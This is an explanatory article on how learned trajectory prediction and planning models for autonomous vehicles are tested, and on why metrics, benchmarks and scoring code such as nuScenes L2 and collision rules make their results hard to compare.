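# How Learned Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Is Validated, and Why Results Are Hard to Compare

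## What learned driving models do and how they are tested

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that software drives for part or all of a journey. The software must detect what is around the vehicle, predict where other road users will go, and choose a path among them. Engineers used to write most of this software by hand, as rules and cost functions. Much of it now consists of neural networks trained on many hours of recorded human driving to produce forecasts or driving plans.

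Neural networks are used in particular for trajectory prediction and planning. Trajectory prediction means forecasting the positions of other road users over the next few seconds. Planning means choosing the future path and speed of the vehicle that the software drives, called the ego vehicle. Researchers have built several quite different kinds of test to determine whether a network does either job well enough to trust in traffic.

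The ego vehicle approaches a junction without traffic lights, where its route turns left. Traffic drives on the right. A cyclist rides ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane, and an oncoming car has priority.

### From sensors to steering

The traditional design splits the work among modules. *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sarker, Maples and colleagues, 2024) lists these as perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects, such as a bicycle 15 metres ahead or a car 60 metres away and approaching. Localisation finds the autonomous vehicle's position on a map. Prediction then estimates how each object will move. A second or two of observation may not show whether the cyclist will ride straight on or turn left, so prediction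 models usually output several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each path.

Planning has to settle on one path, but unlike prediction it has a goal (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021, *nuPlan*). The ego vehicle's software has its own route but not the oncoming driver's. At this junction, a sensible plan is to slow down behind the cyclist, let the oncoming car pass and then turn. Another is to stop at the line and wait. Both are good driving, but either can score poorly when compared with the single path a human happened to take.

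Control, the last module, turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A heavy vehicle and a small car need different commands to follow the same path. For this reason, *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a learned planner from the self-driving company Waymo, outputs a path, and a separate controller computes the commands.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned system that turns sensor data into a planned trajectory. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole system for the final driving output, even if it still produces lane maps or object lists along the way.

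With a modular system, an engineer who finds that the car ignored a cyclist can check whether perception missed the bicycle or planning disregarded it. Guan and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the connections between modules, because a perception module can do well on a detection measure that has little to do with what the planner needs, and a simplified or late list of objects discards information that was in the images. Joint training removes that mismatch but makes failures harder to trace. The choice of design also affects testing. A planner that reads a list of objects needs only positions, speeds and a map, which a simulator can easily supply, whereas an end-to-end model needs camera images from every position the vehicle reaches, including positions where no camera has recorded.

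### Learning by imitation, and why small errors grow

Most learned planners begin with imitation learning. The training data consist of pairs: an observation *o*, which is what the sensors or the perception module delivered at one moment, and a target *y*, which is what the human driver did next. Training searches for the network π that makes the average loss

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

as small as possible over all N pairs, where L measures the gap between the network's output and the driver's action or path. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give this as the first training stage of current end-to-end models. Nobody has to write the answers in by hand, because the next few seconds of the recording are the answer. Prediction data have the same property, for which the term in *Argoverse 2* (2023) is self-labelling. It explains why recorded driving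 is such a cheap source of both lessons and exam questions.

The training pairs come only from places where a competent human driver went. In *ALVINN*, which describes a small network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, Pomerleau already warned that training must include how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake. In a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he explained that the human keeps to the centre of the road, so the training data contain no examples of recovery. To supply them, he shifted each camera image sideways in software to make 14 copies, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and corrected the steering answer for each copy.

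The same thing can happen with speed at the junction. If the model brakes slightly late, the ego vehicle will be closer to the cyclist, and moving faster, than any human driver in the recordings was at that point. The next input therefore differs slightly from the training data, the next output is likely to be slightly worse, and the vehicle moves further from the situations in that data. Researchers call this compounding error, and they call the mismatch between training inputs and driving inputs distribution shift.

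*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how errors can compound when a model imitates an expert. Suppose a model chooses the wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert encountered, and it drives for T steps. If its mistakes did not affect later steps, it would make about Tε of them. But a mistake can happen at any step and, in the worst case, make every later step wrong too, so the expected number can reach T²ε. With ten decisions a second for ten seconds (T = 100) and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 in the first case and up to 10 in the second.

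How much harm a mistake does in practice depends on how easily it can be corrected. Ross and colleagues write *u* for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This is tiny for a ten-centimetre drift in an empty lane and very large for pulling out in front of the oncoming car. If a model has error rate ε on the situations that *its own* driving produces, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T when *u* stays small. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), aims for a low error rate on those situations. The learner drives, an expert labels each situation it got into with the right action, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset.

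DAgger is hard to use safely around real cyclists, because a partly trained model has to do the driving. Bansal and colleagues instead trained on artificial examples. They took recorded paths, shifted the midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the vehicle by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. Some of these paths run off the road or into other vehicles. Extra loss terms penalise the network for collisions and for leaving the road, which gives it some training on events missing from the recordings.

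Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain imitation can do much better than the older T² bound suggests. The extra cost grows only in proportion to T, and does not grow with T at all if the total possible cost has a fixed ceiling. Their proof applies when the expert is consistent, the model uses the same rule at every step, the candidate models include the expert's own rule, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's actual choice.

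Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, replied that guarantees of this type require matching the expert's choices exactly, which is feasible when the choices are separate options, like moves in chess, but not when they are continuous quantities, like a steering angle. They constructed systems that damp out disturbances on their own, but in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in use that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the expert's data. This growth in error can be avoided if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. In their constructed example, models that commit to several actions at a time also did far better.

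Neither proof is specifically about driving, and their worst cases are deliberately constructed. For testing, this means that no general formula converts a model's error on recordings into its error while driving, so testers have to let the model drive and observe the result.

Imitation can also teach a model to rely on the wrong cue. When a human driver stops at a stop sign, the recording shows the vehicle already slowing before it halts. Bansal and colleagues point out that a network given the vehicle's past motion can learn to continue the slowing and ignore the sign. Such a network does very well on recordings but never stops when it drives the vehicle itself, because nothing starts the slowing. To prevent this, they hid the past motion in half of their training examples. Developers now often add a stage after imitation, which Yang and colleagues call post-training, in which the model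 learns from a stronger teacher, from comparisons between better and worse manoeuvres, or from rewards for safe and smooth driving.

### Open loop, closed loop and the other road users

In an open-loop test, the model's output never changes what happens next. The tester feeds in the recording of the junction and compares the model's plan with what the human driver did. Half a second later, the model gets the next stretch of the recording, in which the ego vehicle is exactly where the human took it. A model that brakes late gets a small penalty at each moment, but its errors cannot compound because the recording puts it back in the human's position every time.

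In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on the model's output, and the next plan starts from where the vehicle ends up. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe this cycle for nuPlan, a public planning benchmark, in *Towards learning-based planning*. The planner returns a list of future positions. A tracking controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow them, and a simplified model of a car, with one front and one rear wheel, computes the vehicle's new position. If the planner brakes late for a cyclist, the vehicle is too close to the cyclist a second later, and the planner has to continue from there. The controller can also affect the result, because a different one can drive the same plan differently.

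The simulation also needs a rule for how the cyclist and the oncoming car move, and two are common. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. This is realistic while the ego vehicle stays close to the human driver's path, but becomes unrealistic once it leaves that path. Suppose the human driver turned left ahead of the oncoming car, and the car behind followed. If the model waits at the line instead, the replayed car behind drives into the back of it. When proposing nuPlan, Caesar and colleagues noted that the vast majority of interventions in an earlier simulation of this kind happened because the other vehicles did not react.

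Reactive agents are simulated road users that respond to the traffic around them. In nuPlan they follow the centre of their lane and set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research that depends on the gap to the vehicle in front. The car behind would now brake, but the cyclist would still move as recorded. Karnchanachari and colleagues apply the formula only to vehicles and replay pedestrians and cyclists from the recording, because those road users are, in their view, often uncooperative and hard to model. A test described as reactive may therefore leave out responses from the road users most likely to get hurt.

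### Splits, baselines and the public resources

A model can memorise its training examples, so testers score it on examples it has not seen. They usually divide a dataset into a training split, a validation split for comparing versions during development, and a test split for the final score. The public dataset nuScenes, for example, has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, according to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021). Each scene is kept whole within one split because images half a second apart are nearly the same, and shuffling images at random would put near-duplicates in both training and test. For nuPlan, Caesar and colleagues also proposed that entrants submit their code to a server, which runs it on a secret test set.

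A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, which is a simple or well-known method run on the same test. The simplest baseline in nuPlan drives straight ahead at constant speed and slows only when it exceeds a maximum. A stronger one is a rule-based planner, written by hand, which searches the map for a lane-centre route to the goal and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model. The constant-speed baseline is hard to tell from a human driver on an empty straight road, but at the junction it drives toward the cyclist. If it does well on a test, that test therefore mostly measures driving on empty straight roads.

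Five public resources come up again and again:

- nuScenes holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar and labelled twice a second.
- nuPlan joins 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore to a closed-loop simulator, with sensor data for 128 of those hours.
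- Argoverse 2 has 250,000 prediction scenarios of 11 seconds, of which the model gets five and forecasts six, as *Trajectory Mamba* (2025) describes the format.
- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo mined for interactions between road users in several cities (*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) is its founding paper), gives the model one second of history and asks for the next eight, according to *MotionLM* (2023).
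- CARLA is a simulator that draws artificial streets, traffic and weather, so that a model can drive whole routes from simulated camera images.

The evidence developers offer for their models generally costs more to produce as testing gets closer to real traffic. The first tests measure how far the model's forecasts differ from what other road users actually did, and how far its planned path is from the human driver's. Developers may run these tests on data they gathered themselves, some of which outsiders cannot obtain, or they may train in one city or dataset and test in another. Short simulations start from a real recording and let the model drive for several seconds. Full simulators let it drive entire routes through virtual streets. The last tests take place on public roads, among cyclists and other real road users.

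A score from any of these tests depends on the protocol, meaning the data split, the inputs the model may use, how many seconds ahead it must predict or plan, the code that computes the metric, the controller and the number of runs. Changing any one of these can change the score even if the model stays the same, so a score reported without its protocol is very little evidence of how the model drives and cannot be ranked against another.

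## How predictions of other road users are scored

The easiest way to test a prediction model is to measure how far its forecast lies from the path the road user actually took. Researchers turn those distances into a single number in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two models looks better.

### Distance to the recorded path

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between a road user's predicted and recorded positions over the whole forecast. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between them at the last moment scored.

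ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

A benchmark averages these values over all the road users it scores. The recorded positions contain measurement noise, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), so even a perfect forecast would not reach zero.

Suppose the cyclist rides straight on, and the test measures error at three moments. Model A forecasts one path, which is off by 1, 3 and 6 metres, so its ADE is 3.33 m and its FDE is 6 m.

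A single path that hedges between going straight and turning left may be one that no cyclist would ride. Benchmarks therefore let a model submit K paths and measure only the one that came closest:

minADE_K = min over k of (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₜ‖

minFDE_K = min over k of ‖ŷ_T⁽ᵏ⁾ − y_T‖

Model B submits six paths. One goes straight and is off by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 m, which gives a minADE of 0.6 m and a minFDE of 0.9 m, but B gives that path a probability of only 5%. The other five turn left, have a probability of 19% each, and are off by about 2, 5 and 9 m. Model C submits the same six paths but gives the straight one a probability of 95% and each of the others 1%.

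Both formulas give B and C the same score, which is far better than A's. They do not use the probabilities and count only the path closest to the recording, which cannot be identified in advance on the road. For this reason, *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) reports the average error of 20 sampled paths instead of the smallest. Some planners use only the most probable path for each road user, as *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes. With model B, such a planner would prepare for a left turn that does not happen.

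The gap between the two scores is large in real models too. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) scored DeMo++, a top-ten model on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard. On average, its most probable path ended 3.70 m from the road user's true position, and the best of its six paths ended 1.12 m away.

A larger K also lowers the error without any change to the model. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, by Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, quotes published nuScenes results in which the minADE of the predictor SGNet falls from 1.85 m with five paths to 1.32 m with ten. The paper also reports a theoretical objection that a model trained to minimise a best-of-K error estimates the square root of the true probability density. A spot that is 100 times as likely as another is then predicted to be only ten times as likely, so unlikely manoeuvres look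 more likely than they are.

Papers calculate minADE in two ways. The formula above, which *SAIL* (2026) also uses, picks the path with the smallest average error. Salehi and colleagues pick the path with the smallest endpoint error and report its average error. If one path has errors of 1, 1 and 4 m at three successive time steps and another has errors of 3, 3 and 3 m, the first method gives 2 m and the second gives 3 m.

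Miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the K predicted endpoints falls close enough to the true one, often within 2 m. Model A misses, while B and C hit. Each road user counts only as a hit or a miss, so large errors cannot dominate the score, but with a 2 m threshold an endpoint 2.1 m away counts the same as one 40 m away.

### Scores that use the probabilities

Brier-minFDE, the main score on Argoverse 2, adds a penalty for giving the best path a low probability p:

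Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

Model B now scores 0.9 + 0.95² = 1.80, and C scores 0.90. But the penalty can never exceed 1, so B still beats A, which scores 6, by more than four points.

A harsher option is to weight the error of every path by its probability, as Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* benchmark does alongside the minimum errors. B then has a weighted FDE of 8.60 m and loses to A. However, this score rewards overconfidence. Suppose 60% of cyclists turn left here, 40% go straight, and the two paths end 9 m apart. A model that predicts exactly those odds has an average weighted FDE of 4.3 m, while one that assigns all its probability to the left turn gets a better 3.6 m.

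Mean average precision (mAP) comes from object detection. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the calculation. The scorer draws a window around each true endpoint and ranks all predictions in the dataset by confidence. A prediction is correct if it is the most confident one inside its window, and anything outside the window is a false alarm. The scorer goes down the ranking and tracks precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of road users found so far). The average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. The scorer repeats this for each type of movement, such as straight, left or stationary, and averages the results so that straight driving does not dominate the score. mAP counts extra predictions inside a window as false alarms, whereas soft mAP ignores them.

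If the dataset contained only the cyclist and the window had a radius of 2 m, B's correct path would rank below five false alarms, for an average precision of 1/6. C would score 1 and A would score 0.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how much probability density the model gave to what actually happened. Each path k has a weight πₖ and a spread around every predicted position, which together define a density pₖ,ₜ:

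NLL = −log Σₖ πₖ Πₜ pₖ,ₜ(yₜ)

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better. Scoring only the endpoints, with a round Gaussian spread that has a standard deviation of 1 m, gives A 19.8, B 5.2 and C 2.3. Widening A's spread to 4 m would lower its score to 5.7, almost level with B, because NLL is lower when a model's stated uncertainty matches its errors. Raw values mean little outside one paper. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) leaves the constant log 2π out of its formula, which is common and harmless within a study but lowers the score by 1.84 for every moment scored. Bouzidi and colleagues use a variant, minNLL, that scores only the best of the K paths, which brings back part of the best-of-K problem.

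| Score (lower is better unless marked) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Prefers A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, most probable path | 3.33 | 5.33 | 0.60 | A |
| FDE, most probable path | 6.00 | 9.00 | 0.90 | A |
| minADE, up to six paths | 3.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | B |
| minFDE, up to six paths | 6.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | B |
| Miss at 2 m | miss | hit | hit | B |
| Brier-minFDE | 6.00 | 1.80 | 0.90 | B |
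| Probability-weighted FDE | 6.00 | 8.60 | 1.31 | A |
| Average precision (higher is better) | 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 | B |
| Endpoint NLL, 1 m spread | 19.8 | 5.2 | 2.3 | B |

### Several road users at once

All these scores treat each road user separately, so the best path for the cyclist can come from one guess and the best path for the oncoming car from another. Together the two paths might describe a crash, or a situation that the model never predicted as a whole. A joint score makes the model submit K versions of the entire scene and picks one version for everybody. For N road users, the scene-level form of minADE is

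minSADE_K = min over k of (1/NT) Σₙ Σₜ ‖ŷₙ,ₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₙ,ₜ‖

Suppose one predicted scene has the cyclist exactly right and the car 4 m off, and a second has the reverse. The minADE is zero if the road users are scored separately and 2 m if they are scored jointly. Some researchers also count how often the predicted road users collide with one another. Waymo has a separate challenge for joint forecasts, *Interaction Prediction*, in which a model predicts two interacting road users together for eight seconds.

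### Three benchmarks, three sets of rules

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo Open Motion Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| History given | 2 s | 5 s | 1 s plus the present moment |
| Horizon | 6 s | 6 s | 8 s, scored at 3, 5 and 8 s |
| Paths allowed (K) | 5 and 10 | 6, also 1 | 6 |
| What counts as a miss | more than 2 m off | endpoint more than 2 m off | endpoint outside a rectangle that grows with speed |
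| Who counts | moving road users with a complete recorded future | one chosen road user per scene in the single-agent ranking | up to 8 chosen road users per scene |
| Main score | minADE, minFDE and miss rate | Brier-minFDE | soft mAP |

Which road users are scored affects the results as much as the timing does. Waymo chooses the tracks in its *Motion Prediction* challenge for interesting behaviour and a balance of object types, so the average covers harder cases than a random sample of traffic would.

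Knoche and colleagues reached a minFDE of 1.03 m on Waymo's test set, and DeMo++ reached 1.12 m on Argoverse 2, but these scores can't be used to rank the models. Waymo averages the errors at three, five and eight seconds. If error grew in proportion to time, that average would equal the error at about 5.3 seconds, earlier than the six-second endpoint on Argoverse 2. But the Argoverse 2 model receives five times as much history, which could help it detect that a cyclist has been slowing. The datasets also differ in their cities, maps and mix of road users.

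Papers on the same dataset can also follow different rules. *BEVTraj* (2025) keeps only the nuScenes tracks that lie sufficiently within 35 m of the ego vehicle along each axis, because its model relies on sensor data instead of a map. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) converts the recordings from two samples a second to ten and scores six paths instead of the official five and ten. The two papers' minADE results on nuScenes therefore come from different tests.

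In 2025, Bouzidi and colleagues noted that less than 15 cm of error separated the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, and 8 cm the top 20 on Waymo's. They also found that lower error does not always make the vehicle drive better. Entries are scored on one forecast per road user at a single moment in each scene, whereas a car forecasts continuously. A model that switches between "straight" and "left" every tenth of a second is therefore not penalized for it on these leaderboards.

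### One forecast for every metric

Knoche and colleagues traced how developers design models around the metric that ranks them. Models for Argoverse 2 commonly use winner-takes-all training, which corrects only the predicted path closest to the true one and so matches the definition of minFDE. Many models for Waymo produce 64 candidate paths and delete those too close to a more confident one. Some set the deletion distance by the length of the path, which imitates Waymo's speed-dependent window. In several recent papers, researchers trained different models for different metrics.

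The metrics minFDE and soft mAP reward different choices of predicted paths. Suppose a car will almost certainly go straight but might brake gently or hard. To lower minFDE, a model should put its six endpoints in the likeliest area, so that one lands very close to the car's actual final position. Soft mAP gives no credit for a second endpoint in the same window, so the spare paths should go to unlikely places, such as a side road. A model that does well on one metric therefore tends to score poorly on the other, even if its estimate of what the car might do is just as accurate.

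Knoche and colleagues propose to train a model only on the likelihood of the recorded future and to choose the six paths afterwards, using selection rules they call TraDiE policies. Each rule starts by drawing 3,000 endpoints from the model's predicted distribution. For minFDE, an optimiser moves six points to minimise the average distance from each sample to its nearest point. For soft mAP and miss rate, the rule picks the sample most likely to score a hit, sets aside the windows that sample covers, and repeats until it has six.

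With one set of weights, DONUT-NLL led the published results it was compared with on Waymo in both soft mAP and minFDE. Its soft mAP was 0.502, against 0.480 for the best earlier entry, which combined several models, and its minFDE was 1.030 m, against 1.050 m. The scores depended heavily on the rule for picking the six paths. Picking them for minFDE cut soft mAP to 0.165, and picking them for soft mAP raised minFDE to 1.328 m, worse than every competitor in the comparison.

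The selection step also reversed the ranking of the training methods. On Waymo's validation set, when each model's own six paths were scored, winner-takes-all training had the lowest minFDE, 1.05 m, against 1.09 m and 1.22 m for two versions of likelihood training. After the selection step, the version that had scored 1.22 m was best at 1.02 m, and winner-takes-all was worst at 1.08 m.

The method can also reveal a bad distribution. QCNet, a strong model built for Argoverse 2, got much worse on minFDE after the selection step, going from 1.34 m to 2.96 m in one variant. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to the way QCNet aligns its uncertainty with the road user's last heading, which is wrong when the road bends. Their evidence comes only from Waymo, and early trials on Argoverse 2 suggested that the best variant overfits there. The selected endpoints also do not join into continuous paths,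 so the policies can be used for scoring but not for driving.

### Clean tracks and live perception

All the scores so far assume that the model knows exactly where the cyclist has been. Benchmark histories are nearly exact because the dataset's makers clean the tracks afterwards, using later frames. A moving car has to rely on a detector that finds objects in each sensor reading and a tracker that links them into paths, and both make mistakes.

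Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, replaced the clean nuScenes histories with the output of seven real perception systems. Their main score, forecasting mAP, counts a forecast as correct only if the perception system places the road user within 2 m of its true current position and one of the predicted paths ends within 4 m of the true endpoint. The forecasting mAP of LaPred, an established predictor, fell from 0.757 with clean histories to 0.317 with the best perception system. Its minADE rose only from 1.21 m to 1.67 m, because minADE leaves out road users the detector missed.

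The two scores ranked UniAD, an end-to-end model, and LaPred, running on UniAD's own detections, in opposite order. UniAD had the better minADE (2.07 m against 2.68 m) but the worse forecasting mAP (0.094 against 0.123). Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, had already built simple baselines that exploit this weakness in the standard scores. *DriveMamba* (2026), an end-to-end model, still reports prediction errors only for vehicles that it detected within 1 m of their true position.

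Xu and colleagues then introduced one kind of error at a time. Position errors degraded the forecasts most. Swapped identities had little effect, and LaPred still scored 0.730 when it was given the true positions but a real tracker's identity assignments. Brief gaps in detection may be tolerable too. In *ADPerf* (2025), dropping detection frames barely changed the forecasts of an older model, Trajectron++, though the test never dropped more than two frames in a row at ten frames a second.

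In June 2026, Salehi and colleagues measured how position noise affects predictions. They added small random errors to the Argoverse 2 histories of road users within sensor range. For road users that were out of range or hidden, they assumed that other vehicles send the positions by radio, with a typical error between 0.1 and 2 m. With a typical error of 0.1 m, the minFDE of DeMo++ over six paths rose from 1.12 m to 1.48 m. With 2 m, it reached 3.29 m, and the miss rate rose from 12% to 32%.

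The result at 0.1 m is surprisingly bad for such a small error, and the noise model may partly explain it. The researchers drew a new error every tenth of a second. If two successive positions are each off by about 0.1 m, they can produce a false speed of around 1.4 m/s, roughly walking pace. Errors from real trackers tend to persist from one frame to the next, as Da Silva Martins and colleagues point out, so they distort speed less.

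Da Silva Martins and colleagues trained a pedestrian predictor called VISTA on clean tracks, then checked its stated uncertainty on real tracker output from fixed cameras. The regions that should have contained the pedestrian 95% of the time did so 25.6% of the time. Training on simulated drifting errors, with guidance from a second model that had seen clean tracks, raised this to 86.2% and cut minADE over 20 paths from 1.57 m to 0.56 m. It also enlarged the regions from 0.84 to 8.03 square metres.

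Retraining helped much less in Xu and colleagues' experiments, raising LaPred's forecasting mAP by at most 0.022. The two findings are compatible because retraining can teach a predictor to rely less on jittery tracks but not to forecast a cyclist the detector missed, and only Xu and colleagues penalise such misses.

Zabolotnii and colleagues ran four learned pedestrian predictors inside a complete driving system, using just over four hours of raw recordings from a car in Tartu, Estonia. When each model predicted a single path, none beat a rule that assumes every pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction. The rule's average error was 1.61 m, and the learned models' average errors ranged from 1.75 to 2.59 m. With ten predicted paths, the best learned model's error fell to 0.92 m, but the rule had only one attempt. The learned models had trained on other datasets, and many pedestrians in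 Tartu were standing still, which favors the rule. The paths treated as ground truth came from the car's tracker.

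## How planned trajectories are scored against human driving

Researchers score a learned planner on recordings much as they score a forecast, by measuring how far its path lies from the path a human took. The most common version uses nuScenes. At each labelled moment, the model receives the sensor data up to that point and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It returns six planned positions for the ego vehicle, one for every half second of the next three seconds. Researchers then calculate the L2 error, which is the distance in metres between these positions and the ones the human driver reached. They also place a box the size of the ego vehicle at each planned position and check whether it overlaps another road user at that moment, which gives the collision rate.

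A planner is scored on a single trajectory, while a forecasting model is allowed several predictions, so a good plan at a junction scores badly if the human driver went a different way.

Three end-to-end models that work from camera images, ST-P3 (2022), UniAD (2023) and VAD (2023), set the pattern for this test. UniAD's scoring code differs from that of the other two, and later papers copied one version or the other. Papers using either version report an error in metres and a collision rate in per cent, so their results look alike.

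### Two ways to average the same errors

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ActiveAD*, wrote out both rules. Let e₁ to e₆ be the average errors at the six half-second steps. UniAD's rule reports the error at exactly k seconds, for k = 1, 2 and 3:

L2(k) = e₂ₖ

The rule in ST-P3 and VAD reports the average of all errors up to that moment:

L2(k) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₂ₖ) / 2k

Papers then average the three values into one main figure. For example, a plan might be off by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.1 m at the six steps.

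| Rule | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.30 m | 1.00 m | 2.10 m | 1.13 m |
| ST-P3 and VAD | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.93 m | 0.54 m |

The same plan looks twice as good under VAD's rule as under UniAD's because VAD's rule counts early errors, which are small, several times. Positions in the first second count toward all three values in the average and those in the last second count toward only one, so the first second gets 61% of the weight in the headline figure and the last second gets 11%. UniAD's rule weights the positions at one, two and three seconds equally and ignores the ones in between.

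The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose one plan has successive errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 m, and another has errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 m. The first plan scores better under UniAD's rule, with an error of 0.60 m against 0.77 m. The second, which starts closer to the human trajectory but drifts further from it, scores better under VAD's rule, with 0.38 m against 0.45 m.

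The scoring rule can change how real planners compare. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, ran sixteen hand-written planners on the output of UniAD's perception, so that only the planning step differed from UniAD. UniAD's plans scored 0.947 m under UniAD's rule and 0.648 m under VAD's. One hand-written planner, which follows a fixed curve along the road and chooses only its speed, almost matched UniAD under UniAD's rule, at 0.949 m, and clearly beat it under VAD's, at 0.540 m.

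Papers have also put figures from both rules in one table. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lists its own model at 0.29 m, scored with ST-P3's code, beside UniAD at 1.03 m, a figure taken from the VAD paper and calculated under UniAD's rule. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports UniAD's error as 1.03 m under UniAD's rule and 0.69 m under ST-P3's. With both models scored under ST-P3's rule, Zhai and colleagues' model still has the lower error, but by 0.40 m instead of 0.74 m.

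### What counts as a collision

The two versions also count different road users as obstacles. According to Lu and colleagues, UniAD's code counts only vehicles, while the code of ST-P3 and VAD counts vehicles and pedestrians. Under UniAD's rule, a plan that runs through a pedestrian has no collision.

UniAD and VAD also add up collisions differently over time. Suppose a plan, checked every half second, clips a parked car at two seconds and touches nothing at any other step. UniAD's rule records one collision at two seconds and none at one or three, for an average of 0.33. VAD's rule averages over all the steps up to each horizon, which gives 0, 1/4 and 1/6, or 0.14 on average. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected that a plan has still crashed even if it touches nothing afterwards. They count the crash at every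 horizon that includes it, so the same plan scores 0, 1 and 1, or 0.67 on average.

Collision checks can also report crashes that did not happen. The usual code maps the scene from above onto a grid of 0.5 m squares and marks those that road users occupy. If the ego vehicle passes 30 cm from a parked van, both can fall in the same square, and the code reports a crash. Zhai and colleagues ran this test on recorded human drives, none of which contained a collision, and it reported one in about 2% of them. With 0.6 m squares the share rose to 3.0%. Most of the models being compared have collision rates below 1%, so a grid this coarse cannot show which is safer.

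A plan lists positions but usually no headings, and Li and colleagues found that existing code kept the ego vehicle's box pointing the way the vehicle faced at the start. Towards the end of the left turn at the junction, the real car points down the side road while the scorer's box still points up the old one. The scorer can then miss a collision with another car or report one that would not happen. Li and colleagues estimated the heading from successive positions and shrank the grid squares to 0.1 m. *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the heading in the same way but drops the grid and checks directly whether the two vehicles' boxes overlap.

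All of these tests still rely on log replay, so they can also count a collision against a plan because the recorded car behind does not brake.

Differences between tests can reverse a conclusion about a model's design. After UniAD's network produces a plan, a separate step moves the planned positions away from places where the model expects other road users. This step cut UniAD's collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% on Li and colleagues' test, but raised it from 0.25% to 0.61% on Sun and colleagues' test. Both groups found that it increased the L2 error. Li and colleagues also found that the step, which takes no account of the road's edge, raised the curb collision rate (how often a plan touches that edge) from 1.72% to 7.83%.

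Look found the same kind of reversal between a learned planner and a hand-written one. Of the sixteen, a lattice planner had the lowest L2 error. It generates many smooth paths with different sideways offsets and end speeds, then picks the best-scoring one that hits nothing. On Li and colleagues' test, it collided in 0.14% of cases, compared with 0.53% for UniAD's planner. On UniAD's test, it collided in 0.75%, compared with 0.28% for UniAD's planner. Most of the lattice planner's extra collisions came from two scenes in which the ego vehicle was standing still and UniAD's test put the vehicle's box in the wrong place. Li and colleagues' finer test is therefore more reliable for this comparison, though Look had tuned the lattice planner on nuScenes training scenes for low L2 error and few collisions.

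These choices make it hard to say how well even one well-known model performs. The table lists the figures for UniAD. In it, "final step" means the step that moves the plan away from traffic.

| Reported by | Scoring | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | UniAD's rule | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| Sheng and colleagues | ST-P3's rule | 0.69 m | 0.12% |
| Look, newer release of UniAD | UniAD's rule | 0.95 m | 0.28% |
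| Look, newer release of UniAD | Li and colleagues' test | 0.65 m | 0.53% |
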